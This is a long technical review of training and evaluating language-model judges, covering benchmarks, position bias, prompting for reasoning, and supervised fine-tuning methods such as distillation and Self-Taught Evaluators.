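# Training language-model judges to reason: reinforcement learning compared with prompting, supervised fine-tuning and DPO

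## What a language-model judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates other models' answers. It reads a question and one or more answers, may write out some reasoning, and then picks the better answer or scores each one. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, to choose among several draft answers, and to supply the reward when they train another model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive, on open-ended questions that have no answer key. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

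Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of judges called J1 at Meta, and their paper, *J1*, includes an example of a judge comparing two answers to a combinatorics problem. The problem is to add up the numbers in each two-element subset of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, then add up all those sums. Answer A lists the fifteen subsets and gets 105. Answer B makes a mistake in the last addition. The judge first solves the problem itself, reasoning that each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers sum to 21, so the total must be 5 × 21 = 105. It then checks A's steps, finds B's mistake, and picks A. This choice is called the *verdict*, and everything in the output before it is the *trace*.

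Write $x$ for the question, $a$ and $b$ for the answers, $t$ for the trace and $y$ for the verdict. A judge with weights $\theta$ is then a probability distribution over traces and verdicts:

$$\pi_\theta(t, y \mid x, a, b) = \pi_\theta(t \mid x, a, b)\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x, a, b, t)$$

The order of the two factors matters. The model writes the trace first, and the verdict depends on whatever the trace contains. Run the same judge twice with some randomness in its sampling and it will write two different traces, which sometimes end in different verdicts. The overall probability of a verdict is a sum over every trace that could lead to it:

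$$P_\theta(y \mid x, a, b) = \sum_t \pi_\theta(t \mid x, a, b)\;\pi_\theta(y \mid x, a, b, t)$$

That sum covers too many possible traces to compute, so in practice people sample one trace, or sample several and take a majority vote. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the same sum for their judge EvalPlanner. They split the trace into an evaluation plan and its execution, and treat both as latent variables, meaning quantities that are not observed in the data. In reinforcement learning, a distribution of this kind is called a *policy*, and more recent work such as *JudgePanel* (2026) defines the judge as one.

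The combinatorics example is *pairwise* judging, where both answers are in one prompt. A *pointwise* judge sees one answer at a time, writes a trace, and outputs a score (J1's pointwise version uses 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1). To compare two answers, one runs the judge on each and picks the answer with the higher score. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds *listwise* judging, which compares three or more answers at once. Zheng and colleagues pointed out early on that each format has drawbacks. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 judgments, while pointwise scoring takes ten, but a pointwise judge can miss a subtle difference that is obvious when the answers are side by side.

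### The older alternative: one number per answer

Before judges there were scalar reward models, and there still are. Engineers take a language model, swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number $r(x, a)$, and train the result on preference pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

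$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which pushes the score of the preferred answer above that of the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. A scalar model writes no reasoning trace, so it has to evaluate an answer in a single pass through the network.

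*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an error that a scalar reward model barely detects. The model gives a score of 4.48 to an answer that correctly explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gives 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% probability of beating the short wrong answer, while the long wrong answer has a probability of about 54% of beating the correct one. A language-model judge can at least write "this should be superposition" before it decides.

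A judge that can reason is not always more accurate than one that can't, though. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranked the leading systems of mid-2025, and a scalar model with 8 billion parameters came first, ahead of much larger judges.

### The missing label

A row of preference data holds a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the notation above, it supplies $x$, $a$, $b$ and the correct $y$, but not $t$. For example, voters on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots, click on the better answer without explaining why. Li and colleagues list a few datasets that include rationales for the judgments, but these are exceptions. Saha and colleagues write that even where costly expert judgments exist, they come without reasoning steps.

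A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning behind it is sound. In EvalPlanner's illustrative example, the user wants a restaurant's name and type extracted from a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix. Answer A adds the location and price range, while Answer B gives only the two requested attributes. The judge correctly picks B, but its reasoning faults both answers for writing "pub" instead of "French pub", which looks like a mistake, since French is presumably the cuisine. If the data label only the verdict, the whole output still counts as correct.

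Every way of building a reasoning judge has to do something about the blank.

- **Prompting** leaves it blank: the developer asks for reasoning and accepts whatever trace the model already tends to write.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example outputs, which either skip the trace or contain one that some model wrote on its way to the correct verdict.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** takes a fixed set of sampled judgments and makes those that ended correctly more probable relative to those that ended wrongly.
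- **Reinforcement learning** has the judge write fresh traces throughout training and rewards each one according to the verdict it reached.

The claim under examination is that developers should use reinforcement learning to train a judge's reasoning, rewarding whatever leads to correct verdicts, rather than merely request the reasoning in a prompt or have the judge copy it from examples. Whitehouse and colleagues make this claim directly, comparing J1 with prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and judges trained with DPO. The claim could fail in two ways. The reward might carry too little information to improve the reasoning, since it is one bit for several hundred words. Or reinforcement learning might work, but no better than a method that needs less compute and uses the same labels.

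### Pairs with a known answer

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires pairs of responses whose correct verdict is already known. Most of this testing uses six benchmarks, which differ widely in who or what decided the correct verdicts.

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench mostly from existing datasets, with humans verifying which answer in each pair should be preferred. Some pairs set a strong chatbot's answer against a weak one's. Others set correct code against buggy code, a refusal against a harmful reply, or a proper answer against a polished answer to a slightly different question. Liu and colleagues criticise the strong-against-weak pairs because a judge can choose correctly by recognising the strong model's style.

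In most RM-Bench pairs, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the wrong one contains a subtle error. Unit tests determine which answer is correct in the code pairs, known solutions do the same for maths, and human annotators checked the chat pairs. Each answer comes in three styles (short, long, and long with formatting), so each question yields nine comparisons, matching every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one. The "hard" comparisons are those where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. On these, the best scalar reward models of 2024 scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

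For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) took difficult exam, logic, maths and programming questions with known solutions, sampled several answers to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. An automatic checker labelled the answers, and a second model screened out those that had failed only on formatting. The resulting pairs of right and wrong answers are uniform in style and hard to judge. They are hardest for the model that wrote them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 64% to 45% when it judged pairs of its own answers.

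*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which consists of two tests. The first uses votes by about 6,000 Chatbot Arena users, so a verdict is correct if it matches the preference of the user who voted. The second pairs correct with incorrect answers to questions from five standard benchmarks, and each benchmark's own checker determines which answers are correct. A judge could improve on one test and get worse on the other, and an average of the two scores would not show this.

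FollowBenchEval, which Saha and colleagues built alongside EvalPlanner, is narrower. Each instruction has up to five constraints, such as a word limit, and only one of the two answers meets all of them.

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, changes the format by giving each question one right answer and three wrong ones. Most of the questions are new and come from real users. To label the answers, programs checked whether they followed precise instructions, people verified every maths and safety item, and two language models had to agree on factual accuracy. Models therefore partly define the correct verdict in the factual category. A small "ties" category uses questions with several right answers, such as "name a colour of the rainbow", and has its own scoring rule.

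### One order or both

The order of the answers can sway a pairwise judge, which complicates scoring. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice and showed judges the two near-equivalent answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 24%, mostly because it preferred whichever answer came first. That test was deliberately severe and the models are old, but newer models are also affected. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four current Claude and GPT models compared computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects, and swapping the order changed between 11.7% and 20% of their preferences. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that the first slot has an average advantage of 8.6 points, and 25 points for the worst-affected system.

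Hence *position-consistent accuracy*: the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. For $N$ pairs with correct verdicts $y_i^*$ it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y(x_i,a_i,b_i) = y_i^* \ \text{ and }\ y(x_i,b_i,a_i) = y_i^*\,\big]$$

where the verdict names the answer itself, whichever slot it occupies. A coin-flipping judge scores 50% in one order and 25% in both, since it has to be lucky twice. A judge that always chooses the first answer also scores 50% in one order, provided the correct answer comes first half the time, but 0% in both. The proviso is a real one. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much a judge's prompt affects its decisions, always put the correct answer first, and most judges received a perfect score that reflected only the layout.

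If a judge changes its verdict on a pair when the responses are swapped, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Ties aside, its average single-order accuracy therefore equals its position-consistent accuracy plus half its flip rate. For example, a judge that never flips and one that flips on half the pairs can both average 75% in single-order accuracy, but the first has a position-consistent accuracy of 75% and the second 50%.

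Chance levels also depend on the kind of judge. A judge that always prefers the longer answer scores 50% under either rule if length is unrelated to correctness, because its verdict doesn't change when the answers swap places. A scalar reward model with meaningless scores also gets 50%. But a pairwise judge that flips a coin would score only 25% under the two-order rule that Tan and colleagues use, so they are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's 51% on JudgeBench as no better than random guessing.

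Allowing ties also changes the chance baseline. JudgeBench accepts a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other, so a judge that guesses evenly among "A", "B" and "tie" scores 1/9 + 2/9, or 33%, the highest expected score for random guessing under that rule. *mimeo* (2026) makes the same point about consistency rates, whose chance level depends on how often the judge calls ties. Pointwise judges score each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't affect them, but they sometimes give a right and a wrong answer the same score, which does not count as a correct verdict.

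| Benchmark | Size | Usual scoring | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | one order | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 questions, mostly with four answers | best of four | 25% |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 questions, nine style pairings each | one order or both | 50% or 25% |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs from GPT-4o, 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | both orders | 25%, or up to 33% with ties |
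| PPE, human votes | 16,038 pairs, ties dropped for accuracy | one order | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 questions, five pairs each | one order | 50% |
| FollowBenchEval | 205 pairs | both orders | 25% |

The EvalPlanner and J1 scores in the RM-Bench row may not be directly comparable. Saha and colleagues state that they score RM-Bench with the responses in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues state that they use one random order, but the 82.1% they list for EvalPlanner is the same figure that Saha and colleagues published. If both descriptions are accurate, EvalPlanner was scored more strictly than J1.

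Larger benchmarks also measure accuracy more precisely. At an accuracy around 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points with 350 pairs and nearly 7 with FollowBenchEval's 205. For PPE's correctness half, it is 1 to 2 points, depending on how similar the five pairs from each question are. JudgeBench's coding category has only 42 pairs, so one pair changes the accuracy there by 2.4 points. Comparisons between two judges tested on the same pairs can be somewhat more precise than these margins imply, because both judges face the same easy and hard cases.

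Finally, some of the labels are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the pattern of 114 models' answers to flag items that may be mislabelled in seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. One RM-Bench chat item has a reference answer that is plainly false. Land also found that one leading reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, which could mean that test items leaked into its training data or that it was tuned too closely to the benchmark. Label errors matter most on RewardBench, where the better judges score above 90% and a point or two can decide the ranking.

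## Asking for reasoning in the prompt

The easiest way to get a reasoning judge is to ask an existing chat model for an explanation before the verdict. The developer writes a prompt $p$, pastes in the question and the answers, and samples a trace and a verdict from $\pi_{\theta_0}(t, y \mid p, x, a, b)$. The weights $\theta_0$ stay as released, so the developer can influence the trace only by changing $p$.

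### What goes into the prompt

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a pairwise prompt that listed criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They instructed the model to ignore the order and length of the answers, write a short explanation, and then give its verdict in a fixed format that a program could read.

With this prompt, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. In one example, a customer buys five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45, which comes to 280 dollars. One of the two answers gave 295. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly (100, 90 and 90) but then wrote that they add up to 295. It got 280 when it was given the question without the answers.

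Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading cut the failures to 6 in 20. It still often copied a mistake from the answers, because they were already in the prompt. Splitting the job into two calls cut the failures to 3 in 20. GPT-4 first answered the question alone, and the researchers then added that answer to the judging prompt as a reference. The reference is a sample from $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$, without $a$ or $b$, so the answers being judged can't influence it.

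Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three finished judgments to the prompt as examples. GPT-4 then gave the same verdict in both answer orders for 77.5% of pairs, up from 65%. But each call cost four times as much, and they left the examples out of their main experiments.

Another option is to run the same prompt several times and take a majority vote. If a judge has a 60% chance of getting a particular pair right, a vote over five independent runs raises that to 68%, but if the chance is 40%, the vote lowers it to 32%. Voting makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely, so it helps only on pairs that the judge would get right more than half the time.

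Averaging a judge's scores over several runs works better than taking a majority vote. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of tasks with hand-written scoring criteria. The correlation with human scores was 0.635 for a single run that always picked the most likely next word, 0.647 for a majority vote over five sampled runs, and 0.666 for the mean of those five runs. Unlike a vote, a mean can fall between 4 and 5 when the runs are split between those scores.

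Some pipelines use each model call for a different task. *Verdict* (2025), a software library for building them, includes a judge in which four calls generate arguments for and against each answer and a fifth generates the decision. This judge scores 63.55% on JudgeBench.

### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Experiments on asking judges for reasoning have produced much more mixed results than advice to developers suggests. That advice tends to treat the request as obviously good. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), for example, lists "no reasoning required" among the faults of a vague judge prompt.

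Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, tested two untrained models on RewardBench as baselines for a judge they were training. Asking for reasoning lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 68.8% to 58.8%. Most of the loss was in the safety category, where its score fell from 76.5% to 50.8%, about what guessing would give. The model may have refused to discuss the harmful replies in those pairs and given no usable verdict, but we can't tell from the scores alone. Qwen2.5-7B's score barely changed, from 77.4% to 77.5%, and no category moved by more than 1.4 points.

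Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) got nearly the opposite result for a very similar model in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. When choosing the better of two answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.9% on RewardBench without an explanation and 68.9% with one. Asking for reasoning therefore moved the scores of two successive releases of the same small model ten points in opposite directions on the same benchmark. The prompts were worded differently, and Wang and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders. They acknowledge trying only one wording per setting. Neither figure looks like a good estimate of the general effect of reasoning.

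The same team found that explanations usually hurt when the judge gave scores, though it matters how the score is read. A model assigns a probability to every score from 1 to 9, and the usual practice is to take the most likely one. Wang and colleagues also computed the mean, weighting each score by its probability. If a judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 for one answer, and 90% on a 7 and 10% on an 8 for the other, the most likely scores tie at 7, but the means are 7.4 and 7.1. Using means, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one answer at a time on RewardBench, got 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without.

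Wang and colleagues attribute this to the trace making the model too sure of its score. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. This fits the sum over traces in the previous section, where a single trace is only one term. The score after that trace reflects one line of reasoning and leaves out the doubt that other traces would have raised. Averaging over many traces should restore some of that doubt, but they didn't test this.

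Reasoning also seems to matter less when the prompt is already informative. Yamauchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o both scoring criteria and a reference answer, and its correlation with human scores was 0.664 without reasoning and 0.666 with it. When they removed the criteria and the reference answer, the correlation fell to 0.422 without reasoning and 0.487 with it. Reasoning thus recovered only about a quarter of the drop in correlation.

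There is better evidence that reasoning helps on hard questions with a definite answer. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench when prompted for only a verdict. It scored 56.6% with the prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, which has the model write its own reference answer and then analyse both responses. This meant it judged 20 more of the 350 pairs correctly. Maths improved most, from 66% to 75%, while coding got worse by one pair. Some of the gain may come from JudgeBench's lenient rule on ties, because the Arena-Hard prompt allows ties.

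*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared prompts on four human-labelled datasets on following instructions, and found that the Arena-Hard prompt did worse overall than one that asked directly for the verdict. Across 25 open models, the direct prompt averaged 66.2% and the Arena-Hard prompt 64.8%. With GPT-4o the gap was wider, 85.7% to 83.0%. The Arena-Hard prompt did better on MT-Bench's human votes but worse on pairs designed to mislead judges.

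| Judge and test | Verdict only | Reasoning first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, RewardBench, pairwise | 68.8% | 58.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench, pairwise | 77.4% | 77.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench, pairwise | 58.9% | 68.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, RewardBench, pairwise | 89.7% | 88.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench, pointwise, likeliest score | 72.2% | 69.6% | Wang and colleagues |
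| GPT-4o, JudgeBench, Arena-Hard prompt | 50.9% | 56.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, four instruction datasets, Arena-Hard prompt | 85.7% | 83.0% | Liu, Shi and colleagues |

The last two rows don't isolate the effect of asking for reasoning as well as the others do, because the Arena-Hard prompt also changes the instructions and the verdict format.

It may even be better to put the explanation after the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two models judge whether medical and scientific answers met particular criteria, and treated the majority verdict of three stronger models as correct. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate arrangement in five of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can anchor the verdict that follows it, whereas an explanation written after the verdict can't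 change it. Five of eight settings is weak evidence, and the verdict-first judges were also more likely to say that an answer met a criterion. Their explanations agreed with their verdicts more often, but this is to be expected when a model is justifying a verdict it has already given.

Reasoning has a clearer benefit for judges' consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation made most judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that detailed instructions and reasoning made ratings of dialogue vary less with the wording of the prompt, but barely improved the judge's ability to tell good replies from bad ones.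 These gains don't translate directly into accuracy, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

### Searching for a better prompt

If wording matters this much, one can search for good wording. With labelled pairs, the aim is

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_{\theta_0}(y_i^* \mid p, x_i, a_i, b_i)$$

which is the judge's expected accuracy, with the prompt as the only thing that varies. Nobody can compute a gradient over English sentences in the ordinary way, so the usual approach is to have another language model propose prompts and keep those that score well.

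*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods on customer-service conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. One method gives a strong model the current scoring criteria and some human ratings, and has it write twelve new versions, six from scratch and six as revisions. It then tests all twelve and the current prompt on the same sample and keeps the best. Another, GEPA, has a model read records of past judgments and suggest changes, and it keeps prompts that do well on different parts of the data even if their average scores are lower. Other methods keep the instructions fixed and search for the best set of examples to include.

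The researchers used GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 as judges and repeated the optimisation as new ratings came in. This restored the judges' agreement with the human raters after a deliberate shift in the data. However, no optimisation method or schedule was best in every setting. The experiment also assumed that every conversation received a human rating without delay, whereas real feedback can be late or missing.

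These searches often produce longer prompts. *Multi-Agent LLM Judge* (2025) describes an optimised prompt that differed from the original mainly in its more detailed instructions and specific examples. But more detail can change a judge's strictness without making it more accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models marked 600 question–answer pairs. The design of the prompt rarely changed their accuracy, but detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points.

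A prompt that works for one model may not suit another. Liu, Shi and colleagues tested 15 judging procedures and found seven that significantly beat the plain prompt on average. The best, PrePair, has the model analyse each answer separately before comparing them. But when they scored each procedure with the model that suited it best, PrePair came seventh.

These additions also use more compute. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that techniques such as adding examples improved small Qwen3 models only modestly, with more than eight times the compute. Turning on the reasoning those models had learned in training improved them by about 10 points with less than twice the compute.

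### What prompting can and can't change

The case for prompting is mostly practical. It requires no training run, so a developer who wants brevity to count for more can edit a sentence in the prompt and use the new judge immediately. It also requires no labels, although without some labels the developer could not detect a ten-point drop like the one in Llama-3-8B.

Prompted judges also improve when the underlying model is better. Tan and colleagues kept the Arena-Hard prompt fixed and changed the model. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1 scored 41% with 8 billion parameters, 52% with 70 billion and 57% with 405 billion, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64%. Models trained to reason scored higher still. These differences are much larger than most differences between prompts. Tan and colleagues also had some of the models answer the underlying questions directly, and found that they were about as accurate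 at solving as at judging. GPT-4o scored 57% at judging and 55% at solving, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% and 65%. Judging these pairs therefore seems to depend largely on the ability to solve the problem, which rewording the prompt cannot supply.

Prompting has no mechanism for favouring the traces that lead to correct verdicts. In the book-purchase example, suppose that 60% of GPT-4's traces end in the false total of 295. Even if the developer has the answer key and has seen the mistake a thousand times, the next trace still has a 60% chance of repeating it, because $\theta_0$ hasn't changed. A majority vote over five traces would raise the chance of error to 68%. Adding "check your arithmetic" to the prompt might help, but someone has to notice the problem and guess the remedy.

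Prompt optimisation does use the answer key, so the objection only partly applies to it. But it evaluates whole prompts, and keeps a prompt if the judge's average performance improves. Kleinkop and colleagues point out that a revision that fixes known failures can break cases the judge used to get right. Given two traces for the same pair under the same prompt, one that caught the error and one that missed it, the search can't make the good one more probable, because that requires changing the weights.

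## Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts and on reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning does change the weights, by training the model to reproduce example outputs. Models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an example output is a sequence $o_1, \dots, o_n$, and the loss on it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x, a, b, o_1, \dots, o_{i-1})$$

Training lowers this loss by making each token more probable given the tokens before it. The formula has no term for whether the verdict is right, so whether the judge learns to give correct verdicts depends on which examples the developer picks.

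Researchers use "SFT" for at least four ways of choosing training targets, and often don't make clear which one they are comparing with reinforcement learning. In the table, $y^*$ is the correct verdict, $e$ is an explanation that follows it, $t'$ is a trace from a stronger model, and $t$ is a trace from the judge itself.

| Kind of SFT | What the judge learns to write | Loss on one example |
|---|---|---|
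| Verdict-only | the verdict | $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,a,b)$ |
| Verdict-first | the verdict, then an explanation | $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,a,b) - \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x,a,b,y^*)$ |
| Distillation | a stronger model's trace, then the verdict | $-\log \pi_\theta(t' \mid x,a,b) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,a,b,t')$ |
| Rejection sampling | one of its own traces that ended correctly, then the verdict | $-\log \pi_\theta(t \mid x,a,b) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x,a,b,t)$ |

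When the output includes a reasoning trace, the verdict is a token or two among several hundred, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the trace. The sentence that determines the verdict gets no more weight than a polite opening.

### Verdicts alone

Verdict-only SFT uses existing preference data unchanged and needs no reasoning traces. The trained judge is fast because it outputs only a label. But learning to use any input feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, even if the feature is unrelated to the quality of the answers.

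Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case. Their judges read the log of an AI agent playing a text game and name the step where the agent went wrong, so the verdict is a step number. The benchmark's developers had created each error by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. As a side effect, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 logs. A rule that ignores what the reasoning says and picks the last step with any reasoning scores 99.7%.

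Xu and Gao fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to output the step number. They trained each model twice, which gave four judges, and always tested on tasks that were not in the training data. Before training, the 1.5B model scored 5.5% and the 8B model 51.4%. Afterwards all four judges scored 99.7% or 100%, while GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8%. The researchers then had another model fill the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible sentences about the task, leaving the error where it was. The 1.5B judges fell to 2.3% and 0.6%, and the 8B judges to 64.0% and 68.8%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and the original Qwen3-8B lost 4 to 9 points.

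The judges had not simply learned to pick the last step that had reasoning. When the reasoning ran to the end of the log, at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the final step, and the rest of the answers that became wrong moved to other steps after the error. A control supports the view that accuracy depended on where the reasoning stopped. In the two judges that Xu and Gao tested this way, adding a stock sentence to every step before the error did not reduce accuracy. Adding the same sentence after the error reduced the 1.5B judge's accuracy by 59 points, but the 8B judge's by only about one.

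The audit covered one agent system and one way of injecting errors, and it did not include a judge trained to reason. I would not assume that reasoning or reinforcement learning prevents the problem. Using the cue led to correct verdicts during training, so a reward for correct verdicts would have reinforced it too.

### Verdict first, explanation second

Most early open judges were trained on the outputs of larger models. GPT-3.5 generated the training outputs for *PandaLM* (2023), each with a result, then a reason, then a reference answer. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, which cost about $4,000, to train models of 7 to 33 billion parameters to write two scores and then an explanation. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) distilled GPT-4's feedback, placing it before the score.

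An explanation written after the verdict cannot change it, but training on explanations can still affect the model's verdicts because the same weights produce both. Putting the verdict first also lets a user skip the explanation to save time. On eight GPUs, the smallest JudgeLM judged 5,000 pairs in 3 minutes without explanations and 50 minutes with them.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a 7B model on 3,500 examples to give GPT-4's explanation before the scores instead of after them. This did not improve accuracy, measured as agreement with GPT-4, which was 75.5% with the explanation first and 75.9% with the scores first. It did reduce position bias, as the gap between the judge's bias towards the first answer and its bias towards the second shrank from 13.1 points to 4.5. The accuracy result may not hold with a larger dataset or a measure other than agreement with the teacher model.

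Much of what these judges learned was how to format their output. Before fine-tuning, Vicuna-13B, a chat model of the kind they started from, failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions. The fine-tuned judges never failed. But they also depended on the prompt format used in training. When the test prompt included a reference answer, a judge trained without references agreed with GPT-4 73.1% of the time, compared with 80.2% for one trained with them. Mixing both kinds of prompt in training closed the gap.

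*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) argues that a judge fine-tuned on a single task "degenerated into a task-specific classifier". The experiment trained models of different designs on the same judging data, including one that wrote its judgment as text and another that output it through a newly added layer without writing any text. The trained judges were much closer to one another than to GPT-4, which suggests that the labels shaped them more than the ability to write did.

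Some evidence suggests that this kind of SFT helps least where judging requires the most reasoning. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeLM's data and measured the improvement in five domains of PandaLM's human-labelled test. The improvement shrank by about 0.4 points of F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) for each extra percentage point of questions that needed reasoning. They conclude that SFT struggles with reasoning. But with only five domains, a trend this strong would appear by chance about one time in six. JudgeLM's examples also put the scores first, so if the researchers kept that order, the judge chose its scores before writing any reasoning. The result is weak evidence about SFT on traces.

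### Copying another model's reasoning

Distillation trains a judge to write its reasoning before its verdict. For Prometheus, GPT-4 wrote 1,000 scoring rubrics and 20,000 instructions. For each instruction, it also wrote five answers meant to earn scores from 1 to 5, with matching feedback. A 13B Llama 2 model trained on this data had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores across 45 rubrics, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. Distillation can also make a judge more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, M-Prometheus-3B, a later judge in the same line, had an inconsistency of 0.245 on easy comparisons, compared with 0.530 for its base model.

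In the Prometheus traces, though, the score existed before the feedback, so GPT-4 was justifying it rather than working it out. A student model can learn from this how feedback for a 2 usually sounds without learning how to tell that an answer deserves a 2.

A more general weakness is that the student trains on the teacher's text but has to continue its own when it judges. If it makes an arithmetic mistake that the teacher never makes, it has seen no example of how to recover. Rejection sampling avoids this mismatch by training the judge on its own traces.

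### Self-Taught Evaluators

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used rejection sampling to train Llama-3-70B-Instruct as a judge without human preference labels. They first made their own labels by generating deliberately bad answers.

1. Take 20,582 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, that a model has classed as needing reasoning.
2. Have Mixtral, another open model, answer each request. Then have it write a similar but different request and answer that one well. The second answer is fluent but off target, so it serves as the worse answer to the original request.
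3. Have the current judge compare each pair 15 times. Throw out the judgments that chose the worse answer and keep one of the others at random. If none is left, drop the pair.
4. Fine-tune the original Llama model on the kept judgments, with equal numbers of wins for "A" and "B". Use the result as the judge in the next round, and go back to step 3.

Asking directly for a bad answer in step 2 also works, but the resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench after one round, compared with 83.8% for the altered request.

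The score on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure with human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 87.0%. A scalar reward model built from the same Llama model and the same human labels scored 88.8%, so the written reasoning did not improve accuracy in that comparison.

The name "self-taught" is slightly inaccurate, because Mixtral wrote the judgments in the first round, which produced two thirds of the total gain. When Llama judged the same Mixtral answers itself, the first round reached only 80.0%. It isn't clear why Mixtral's traces worked better, but the result doesn't fit well with the idea that a judge learns best from its own traces.

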